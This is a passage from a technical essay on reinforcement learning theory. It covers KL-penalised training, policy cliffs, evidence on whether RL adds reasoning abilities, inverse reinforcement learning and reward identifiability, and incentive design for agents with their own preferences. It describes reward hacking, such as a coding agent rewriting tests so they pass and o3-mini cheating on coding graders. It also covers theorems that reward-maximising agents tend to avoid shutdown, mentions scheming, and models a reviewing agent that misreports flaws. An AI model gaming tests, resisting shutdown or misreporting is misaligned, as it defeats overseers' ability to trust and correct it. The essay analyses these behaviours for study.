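| Honest repair | 20% | 90.9% |
| Rewritten tests | 2% | 9.1% |
| Tests still fail | 78% | 0.02% |

Repairs are still ten times as common as rewritten tests, because both earn the same reward. But the agent now rewrites the tests more than four times as often as before. A weaker penalty wouldn't help, because as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model's behaviour with the failures removed. With no penalty, every mixture of repairs and rewritten tests would earn the same reward, and in Geodesic's idealised model of training, the likelier of the two would keep growing more likely relative to the other.

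### Singling out a random policy

A trainer can also use the formula in reverse to find a reward whose only optimum is a chosen policy p. This works for any p that gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference model sometimes gives. Under the reward r(y) = β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)), the exponential factor is p(y)/p₀(y), so multiplying it by p₀(y) gives p(y). Any other reward with the same optimum differs from this one only by a constant, because the ratios p(y)/p₀(y) fix the differences in reward between responses.

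In the earlier game of rock, paper, scissors, no reward could make even play the only optimal policy. Now suppose a reference model plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, and β is 1. A reward of 0 for rock and log 2, about 0.69, for paper and scissors doubles the weights of those two moves. This makes all three weights equal, so even play is the only optimum. The earlier argument no longer works because the penalty on a mixture of policies is smaller than the average of the penalties on its parts.

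If training doesn't penalize departures from the reference model, a trainer can single out only deterministic policies. Adding that penalty prevents any deterministic policy from being exactly optimal, unless the reference model is also deterministic.

Some trainers instead use an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its choices. This is equivalent to penalising departures from a reference model that chooses all actions equally often. When such an agent makes several decisions in a row, many rewards fit the same policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the formula for working back from the policy to these rewards in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the policy is always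 one of them.

With the penalty, a constant reward no longer makes every policy optimal, because the reference model is the only optimum. A limit on the permitted rewards can therefore exclude policies even if it allows the zero reward. For example, if the trainer sees only whether the tests pass, no reward can change the reference model's ten-to-one ratio of repairs to rewritten tests. A policy with any other ratio, including one that only makes honest repairs, isn't even weakly elicitable.

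### How far the odds can move

No finite reward can raise a response's probability above zero if the reference model never gives that response, or lower it to zero if the reference model sometimes does. Exact zeros matter little for language models, though. As Wu and colleagues explain, the last step of the model's calculation gives every token a positive probability, so any finite response is possible unless the software blocks it. In practice, how much training can change a response's probability matters more.

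If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training multiplies each response's weight by a factor between 1 and exp(1/β). The odds of a response (its probability divided by the probability of all other responses) can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

| Penalty strength β | Largest change in odds | Bad response, at first 1 in 1,000 | Wanted response, at first 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
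| 1 | 2.7 times | 3.7 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 100 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 4.5 in 100 million | 2.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 2 in a trillion | 83% |

With β at 0.1, a model that answered a billion such prompts would still give about 45 bad responses. These figures also assume that the trainer recognises every bad response. If the trainer mistakes a bad response for a good one, training makes it more common, as happened with the rewritten tests.

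The limits depend heavily on the trainer's choices. Only the ratio of reward to penalty matters, so doubling the range of rewards has the same effect as halving β. Trainers can also replace the reference model with the partly trained model and continue training. Nvidia did this several times with ProRL, a small model given unusually long reinforcement learning. Each replacement lets the odds move again by the same factor, so two full rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same result as one round at 0.05.

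### When a small change in reward switches the policy

Without a penalty, a tiny change in reward can have a large effect on the optimal policy. In the first section, the coding agent's policies Repair and Tamper tied when the deduction for rewriting the tests was exactly 1. The only optimal policy is Repair, which never rewrites the tests, if the deduction is 1.01, and Tamper, which always does, if it is 0.99.

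Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that such a switch is possible wherever two actions tie for best. An arbitrarily small change to the reward can make the second action strictly better than the first. To prove this, Xu raises the long-run value of the second action by a small amount δ, then derives a reward that produces the new values and differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)δ. Choosing evenly among tied actions doesn't avoid the problem, because when two actions tie, the slightest advantage for one raises its probability from one half to one.

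If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal long-run value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). A trainer who monitors only the average reward could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

A cliff can't occur where one action is clearly best, so the result matters only if ties or near-ties are common. Xu argues that they are common in language, since many wordings are equally good and a reward for correct answers is the same for sound and faulty reasoning. This seems right, but some of Xu's practical evidence is weaker. Xu cites OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned to cheat on coding tasks under a grader that couldn't detect tampering with the tests, but not under one that penalised it. Those graders differ a great deal, so the case is a better example of an incomplete reward than of a cliff.

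With a penalty for departing from the reference model, the probability of the higher-reward response rises gradually with its lead in reward instead of jumping to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. If one response earns 0.01 more than the other, its probability rises to 52.5 per cent. A lead of 0.1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 1 raises it to 99.995 per cent.

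For agents with an entropy bonus of strength β, Xu proves a general bound. If no reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any group of actions in any state changes by at most

ε / (2β(1 − γ)).

The bound also holds for a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because that penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed adjustment to the rewards. With β = 0.1 and γ = 3/4, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can shift a probability by at most 20 percentage points. A stronger penalty lowers this limit but leaves more probability on the worse actions.

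### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If every reward is 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, then can't fall for any k, as Wu and colleagues note, but it sometimes falls in real training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model reasoning abilities that it lacked before. The paper compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its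 trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the reversal. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set, those that models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The starting model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The starting model gave at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so for 23. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can add new kinds of reasoning.

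Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using thousands of attempts per question on many benchmarks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but the starting and trained models both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

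However, a model that fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 3.7 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The exponential formula with β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 89 per cent. A problem that looked impossible for the reference model could therefore become easy after training that follows the formula exactly.

Later work found that many of the reversals were weaker than they looked. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models under their usual token limits. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and that support disappeared after a correction for testing several models. Token limits also distorted the comparisons. In one pair, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31 per cent of the starting model's answers but only 12 per cent of the trained model's.

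On 1,060 new problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did show reversals, gaining 8 and 11 percentage points on a single attempt but losing about 2 points at 128 attempts. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the evidence did not support a loss.

The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which a trained model settled on one wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Under the exponential formula, both success rates would have risen to the same level, so training had not reached the optimum the formula describes.

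Chen Yang's suggested explanation is that training also sharpens the reference model's probabilities, in effect raising each one to a power above 1. Suppose the power is 2 and a correct answer starts at 10 per cent. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, sharpening alone cuts the correct answer to about 1 per cent. If they are spread evenly over 90 different answers, it raises the correct answer to 53 per cent. A common wrong answer can therefore make a correct one less likely, even when training would otherwise have made it more likely.

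Most of the improvement in released models doesn't seem to involve new abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. When the starting models often ran out of tokens, 82 per cent of the change in score came from how often models finished within the token limit. When they had enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5 per cent held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. In a separate training run, reward raised the success rate on a problem only once the model had found a correct answer to it, so a model's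 failure to explore can keep a behaviour from being rewarded.

In other recent results, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how training is set up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum built around the limits of what a model can solve raised pass@256 above the starting model's level, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly on average. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it directly followed training on text. When the model was trained on worked examples in between, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell.

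Small comparisons can mislead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from one run that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do, because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but a single problem in the set of 30 would account for that drop. Prompts can have the opposite effect, making training appear to expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that apparent gains over many attempts came largely from training undoing a prompt format that had suppressed the model's reasoning. When both models used a format that allowed reasoning, single-attempt success still rose by 7.2 points, but there was no such expansion in the range of problems solved.

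*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the best evidence for new abilities. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reducing a string to the right letter. On the hardest problems, the step-by-step solution was longer than the 256-token limit. The starting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps. For example, if one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a", the model could go straight from "bae" to "a".

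They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved problems beyond the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also correctly applied one shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and training had never required it.

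With a higher token limit, the starting models might solve more of these problems using longer solutions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that reward can produce new procedures than that it makes otherwise unsolvable problems solvable. Even so, a trainer can't assume that training can't produce a behaviour just because the reference model didn't show it in a thousand samples.

The earlier training still matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the original training data so that shortening steps were just as common but followed one another less often, and the model then seldom learned to combine them. What a reward can teach a model may therefore depend on whether the model has practised steps in sequence, even if it already knows each one.

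## What behaviour reveals about reward

A trainer chooses a reward and wants to know what behaviour it will produce. The opposite problem is to work out, from behaviour alone, which rewards would make that behaviour optimal. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and explains why a reward can be more useful than a record of behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists therefore inferred people's preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under a lower one. The accuracy of such predictions depends on the inferred preferences,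 and behaviour in one setting usually fits many rewards that imply different behaviour in another.

### The Ng and Russell condition

Suppose a robot starts each run in a lobby with two doors. The left door leads to a mailroom and the right door to a storeroom, and once the robot is in either room it can only wait there. The discount factor is 1/2, so a reward of 1 for every step in a room is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 on arrival. We see that the robot always goes left.

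Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Take rewards that depend only on the state, and number the actions so that the policy always takes action 1. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under action 1, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and γ is the discount factor. The left side has one number for each state, and none may be negative.

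*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition in a few lines. Each row of (I − γP₁)⁻¹ lists the policy's discounted visit frequencies for the states, from a given starting state, so multiplying the matrix by R gives V, the policy's return from each state. The average return from the next state is P₁V if the agent takes action 1 and PₐV if it takes action a. The agent gets the current state's reward either way, so the policy is optimal exactly when no other action gives a higher average return from the next state.

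The robot has a choice only in the lobby. Going left gives a return of twice the mailroom's reward, and going right gives twice the storeroom's. So the condition requires only that the mailroom's reward be at least as high as the storeroom's.

If R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. In *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides, the lecturer asks students to find an "obvious" reward that satisfies it. Ng and Russell avoid such answers by choosing, from all the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives 1 for the mailroom and −1 for the storeroom. But the evidence doesn't establish the −1, since a robot indifferent to the storeroom would also go left.

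### A cone of rewards for each policy

The coding agent from the first section shows the shape of the solutions. Let a be the reward for attempting a repair, b for rewriting the tests, c for asking for help and w for waiting once the tests pass. The returns are 2a + 2w for Repair, b + 3w for Tamper and 4c for Ask. Repair is therefore optimal exactly when

2a ≥ b + w and a + w ≥ 2c.

An observer who sees the agent follow Repair can learn only that the reward satisfies these two inequalities. If a reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it, and the sum of two such rewards satisfies them too. The rewards that satisfy both inequalities therefore form a convex cone.

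Each corner of the polytope of visit frequencies has a cone of rewards under which it is optimal. Together the cones cover every reward, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. They meet at rewards under which policies tie, and they all contain the zero reward. A sharp corner has a wide cone, so its policy is optimal for a wide range of reward directions. A policy that randomises between Repair and Tamper is optimal only on the thin boundary where their two cones meet.

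### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe another change with this property, potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

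The potential of each state the agent enters is added on arrival and subtracted, with the same discount, at the next step. These terms cancel over a whole run, leaving only the starting state's potential, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Suppose the robot originally gets a reward of 1 for each step it waits in the mailroom. We give the mailroom a potential of 2 and the other two states a potential of 0.

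| Step | Original reward | Adjustment | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to mailroom | 0 | ½ × 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Waiting in the mailroom | 1 | ½ × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Lobby to storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting in the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new reward pays the robot once for entering the mailroom and nothing for staying there. Going left still has a return of 1, and going right has a return of 0. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Apart from positive scaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them unless we know something about the environment.

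An observer often knows the environment, and then many more changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an action can lead to several states, we can raise the reward for one result and lower it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The reward for a move that never happens, such as going through the left door and arriving in the storeroom, can be any number.

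When the agent is always optimal, even more rewards fit its behaviour. We can choose any long-run value for each state, then set the rewards so that the observed actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by as much as we like. For the robot, suppose we choose 0 for the lobby, −4 for the mailroom and 6 for the storeroom. Waiting must then earn −2 per step in the mailroom and 3 in the storeroom. If the left door earns 2 and the right door −5, going left has a return of 2 − 2 = 0 and going right has a return of −5 + 3 = −2. So the robot goes left, even though it earns −2 per step in the mailroom and would earn 3 per step in the storeroom.

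Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that gives every optimal action some probability reveals only which actions are optimal in each state. Recorded runs reveal even less, because they don't show what the agent would do in states it never visits.

### Agents that sometimes choose the worse action

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than one that never does, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much value they lose. Suppose the robot goes left only 73 per cent of the time and has an entropy bonus of strength β = 1. An agent with this bonus follows the softmax rule, which is the exponential formula from the previous section with each action's long-run value in place of its reward and no action favoured at the start.

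The logarithm of the odds of going left is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. It equals the difference in long-run value between the two doors, so we now have an equation where we previously had an inequality:

(left door + mailroom) − (right door + storeroom) = 1.

Each name stands for a reward, either for using the door or for each step in the room. With a discount factor of 1/2, the value of waiting in a room, calculated from the lobby, equals one step's reward.

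Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the solutions for agents of this kind. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that the action leads to s′. For any choice of numbers v(s), exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives each state s the long-run value v(s):

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

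The last two terms are a potential-shaping term with its sign reversed, averaged over the next state. So the observed policy determines the reward up to a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping can't affect such an agent. Shaping shifts the long-run values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the softmax rule depends only on the differences between those values.

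Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent equations and leaves n numbers free, one potential for each state. The robot has four rewards and its policy gives one equation, so three numbers remain free however long we watch it.

Economists reached this result first. Kang credits it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), who studied people whose payoffs vary in ways researchers can't see. If these variations follow a standard bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as for an agent with an entropy bonus, so researchers can't tell from behaviour which explanation is right.

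### Picking one reward from the set

Researchers often add an assumption to select a single reward. Economists usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. John Rust's well-known study of bus maintenance uses engine replacement, whose cost was known, as the anchor. Shehab and colleagues look for rewards with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule.

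For the robot, these assumptions lead to different goals. If we assume that waiting and using the right door earn nothing, the only solution is a reward of 1 for using the left door. Requiring few non-zero entries does not identify a unique solution, because a reward of 1 for the left door and a reward of 1 for each step in the mailroom each have one non-zero entry. The solution with the smallest sum of squares assigns 1/4 each to the left door and the mailroom, and −1/4 each to the right door and the storeroom.

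Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. That is right in the environment where we watched the agent, but the choice of anchor can change the prediction in another environment. There, a robot that wants to use the left door may act differently from one that wants to be in the mailroom.

Another approach assumes the reward depends only on the state. This rules out a liking for the left door and leaves a preference of 1 for the mailroom over the storeroom. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on this assumption when it tries to separate a reward from its shaping terms. Kang shows that the separation also requires an environment without randomness, enough connections between states, and training that reaches an exact optimum.

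More data improves estimates only of what behaviour can identify about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to infinite sets of states and actions. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But an error in the weights that barely affects behaviour adds little to their measure of error, and one that doesn't affect behaviour adds nothing.

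Comparisons can reveal information about reward that demonstrations can't. Skalse and colleagues consider raters who see two behaviours and usually prefer the one with the higher return. They assume that data is unlimited and that mistakes become rarer at a known rate as the gap in return grows.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal |
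| A softmax policy | Potentials, and how the reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |

The robot's complete runs earn 1 in the mailroom and 0 in the storeroom whether the reward is for the door or for the room, so comparing complete runs can't show which is rewarded. We can find out by comparing one step through the left door with one step in the mailroom.

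### Watching the agent somewhere else

A second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity without any raters. Let d be the reward for using the left door minus the reward for using the right, and let e be the reward per step in the mailroom minus the reward per step in the storeroom. The table compares a robot whose reward favours being in the mailroom (d = 0, e = 1) with one whose reward favours using the left door (d = 1, e = 0).

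| Setting | Log-odds of going left | Mailroom robot goes left | Left-door robot goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original building | d + e | 73% | 73% |
| Rooms swapped | d − e | 27% | 73% |
| Original building, discount factor 3/4 | d + 3e | 95% | 73% |
| Run ends at the door | d | 50% | 73% |

Any two of these rows are enough to calculate d and e. Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rewards that depend on the state and action. If two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments or discount rates, their behaviour determines the reward up to a single added constant. They also prove a version for agents with a known deadline, whose choices change as it approaches.

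*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to tell when two settings are too similar. Suppose we shape the reward with one potential in the first setting and another in the second. If both give the same new reward, and it isn't the old one plus a constant, the data can't distinguish the new reward from the old. The robot fails this test because we can add any amount to the rewards for both lobby actions, or for waiting in both rooms, without changing anything in the table. If the robot had more actions in each room, less of the reward would be undetermined.

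The answer is also unreliable when the two settings are similar. If the second discount factor were 0.51 instead of 3/4, the log-odds would be about d + 1.04e. An error of just 0.01 in the measured difference between the settings would change the estimate of e by about 0.25. Cao and colleagues warn that this instability matters in practice, since researchers always estimate policies with some error.

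The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first layout can produce a reward that fails in the second, while a reward learned in the second works in both.

Other players are part of an agent's environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader, such as a ranger patrol, who commits to a policy before a follower, such as a poacher, responds. Suppose rangers visit two sites equally often. The risk of meeting them is the same at both, so the poacher's choice reveals which site has the better animals but not how much the poacher fears rangers. If they visit one site more often, the poacher's choice starts to reveal that fear.

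Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, watching responses to one fixed policy can't guarantee the leader a good policy, however long the leader watches. Their algorithm instead chooses policies that produce informative responses. After K interactions, the leader's loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K, and in the worst case no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

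### Separating goals from planning

All these results assume we know how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward produce a known policy.

Any reward is consistent with the robot's behaviour under some planner. The robot might plan well and be rewarded for being in the mailroom, or it might be rewarded for avoiding the mailroom and always choose the worst available plan. It might also go left whatever its reward is. The same holds for any policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

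Watching the robot in more buildings doesn't always reveal its reward. A planner that perfectly maximises some reward makes the same choices everywhere as one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward, yet helping the robot would mean opposite things in the two cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data wouldn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A planner that ignores its reward needs only that description and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account of a person's goals and biases to be longer because it contains more information.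 Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite goal either.

This part of the argument is less secure than the basic theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the whole realistic account. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that no reasonable language would have such a symbol, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

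Modest assumptions about planning can still rule out many of the strange explanations. If we assume the robot does better than chance at getting what it wants, it can't be trying to avoid the mailroom. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that learns a planner by assuming it is close to noisily rational, meaning it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Other researchers have inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with a person's preferences.

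The result shows that inferring goals requires some assumptions from outside the data, though it doesn't make inferring them hopeless. A wrong assumption can mislead us. For example, if we treat departures from people's goals as random mistakes, someone who wants to stop smoking but keeps doing it will seem to want to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when others are acting irrationally, which suggests that they share assumptions a machine could use.

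### When most rewards favour the same action

Some behaviour reveals little about a goal because it is useful for many goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. Three different rewards can be assigned to being off, in A or in B in six ways. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, shutting down is optimal only in the two cases where being off has the highest reward. With nine states to settle in instead of two, staying on would be optimal in 90 per cent of the possible assignments.

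Turner and colleagues prove general theorems of this kind. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and only the long run matters, the agent above has a power of 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 when it can still choose between A and B.

One theorem shows that, of two actions, the one that keeps more options open is optimal for most rewards, at any discount factor, if two conditions hold. First, the patterns of state visits available after that action must include a copy of those available after the other, with some pairs of states swapped. Second, the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking that action, or an equivalent one, now.

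"Most" here refers to the set of rewards obtained by taking any one reward and reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. At least as many of these rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. The proof pairs each reward that favours the action with fewer options to one that favours the action with more. In the example, swapping the rewards for being off and being in A turns any reward that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

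The symmetry conditions are hard to meet exactly, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that maximise average reward. This version compares only where agents can end up. Given any one state where an agent could stay forever, these agents avoid ending there under most rewards, provided there are at least two other such states. Shutdown is usually such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

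An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, though. In one example, an action leads to a power of 3/4 and the alternative to 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

Designers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who can reward any action in any state can elicit any deterministic policy, including one that accepts shutdown. The theorem shows that a carelessly chosen reward may well favour staying on, not that every reward does. It also means that we learn little about an agent's goal from seeing it avoid shutdown.

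The theorems are about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues caution that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. A more basic objection is that a trained network need not be trying to maximise reward at all. Training uses reward to adjust the network, and may leave it with habits that earned reward in the past. A network with a habit of turning left may have no tendency to resist shutdown. This limits what we can learn from the theorems about real networks, but it doesn't show that they will behave safely, because habits can also work badly in new situations.

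### The robot in a changed building

Suppose a company trains the robot to go to the mailroom by giving it a reward of 1 for each step there. The robot learns to go left every time, which is optimal. The company then sends it to a building where the two rooms are swapped.

| What the robot might be maximising | Original building | Rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in the mailroom | Left | Right |
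| 1 for entering the mailroom | Left | Right |
| 1 for using the left door | Left | Left |
| 2 for the left door, −5 for the right, −2 per step in the mailroom, 3 per step in the storeroom | Left | Left |

All four rewards fit the robot's perfect record in training. The first three give the same return in every possible run there. A robot that goes left purely from habit would also have a perfect record, and it too would go to the storeroom in the new building.

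In the original building, the rewards for entering the mailroom and for using the left door apply to the same step, and both are shaped versions of the company's reward. They differ when the rooms change places. The reward for entering the mailroom still works because its potential adjustment depends on where the robot arrives. The reward for using the left door attaches the adjustment to an action, which is correct only if that door leads to the mailroom.

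Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. Wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old ones, we can choose any average reward for each action and find a reward function that gives those averages and still fits the training data perfectly. In the original building, the robot never reaches the storeroom by going through the left door, so its training can't show what it would gain from doing so.

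The robot may have learned something that fits its training as well as the company's goal does. This doesn't require deception, unlike scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to protect some other goal.

The company could train the robot in both buildings. If the robot always went to the mailroom, that would rule out a simple preference for the left door. But the robot might also get a reward of 2 for every step it spends in the lobby. This extra reward doesn't affect its choices in the two training buildings, because it has to leave the lobby at once. In a third building, where it can wait in the lobby, waiting there forever would have a return of 4, while going straight to the mailroom would have a return of 2 + 1 = 3. The robot would therefore stay in the lobby, even though it always went to the mailroom in training.

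## Agents with preferences and information of their own

The robot that learned to go to the mailroom may have learned to want something else, such as using the left door. If a company keeps rewarding such an agent, the agent will weigh the reward against a goal the company didn't choose. The agent may also know things the company doesn't, such as whether a program it has reviewed really works.

Bergemann and colleagues model both problems. Each agent has a set of actions, its own payoff from each action in each state of the world, a belief about that state (which may be false) and a source of private information. The trainer first commits to a rule. The agent then makes a report about itself, which can be any behaviour the trainer responds to, such as a score on a safety test. The trainer applies the rule to this report to recommend a plan and set the rewards. The agent then receives its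 private information and chooses the action with the highest expected sum of its own payoff and the reward.

### Flag or clear

Suppose the trainer knows an agent's preferences and abilities. The agent reviews programs and sees whether each one has a flaw. The trainer wants it to flag flawed programs and clear sound ones, but the agent gains 1 whenever it clears a flawed program or flags a sound one. The trainer sees only the decision, and gives a reward of F for flagging and C for clearing.

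| Decision | Total payoff if the program is flawed | Total payoff if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | F | F + 1 |
| Clear | C + 1 | C |

The agent flags flawed programs only if F is at least C + 1, and clears sound ones only if C is at least F + 1. Adding the two conditions gives F + C ≥ F + C + 2, which is impossible for any rewards. A huge reward for flagging only makes the agent flag every program, including the sound ones.

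A reward that also depends on whether each program was flawed works. If the trainer learns this later, it can give 2 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The agent then gets 2 for being right and 1 for being wrong.

Disagreement between agent and trainer isn't enough to cause the failure. Suppose another agent likes clearing every program, but gains 3 from clearing a sound one and only 1 from clearing a flawed one. A reward of 2 for flagging makes it flag the flawed programs and clear the sound ones. A reward that depends only on the decision shifts the agent's preference between flagging and clearing by the same amount in every case, so it can work only if the agent's own preference for flagging is at least as strong for flawed programs as for sound ones.

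As in the implementability theorem, the failure also occurs because another behaviour earns the same reward and gives the agent a higher payoff of its own. Suppose 25 out of 100 programs are flawed. An agent that clears those 25 and flags 25 sound ones produces the same number of flags as a correct agent, so it earns the same total reward, but its own payoff is 50 higher.

### The cycle condition

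With more than two things to see, the trainer has to consider longer chains of switches. Let s be the signal the agent sees, a(s) the action the trainer wants after that signal, and U(a, s) the agent's own expected payoff from action a when it has seen s. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some reward on actions makes the target policy optimal exactly when every cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, s_K, returning to s₁, satisfies

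Σ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0, summed over k from 1 to K.

In words, the agent can't gain in total by taking, after each signal in the cycle, the action meant for the next one.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a reward r works. After signal sₖ, the agent must do at least as well with its own target action as with the next one:

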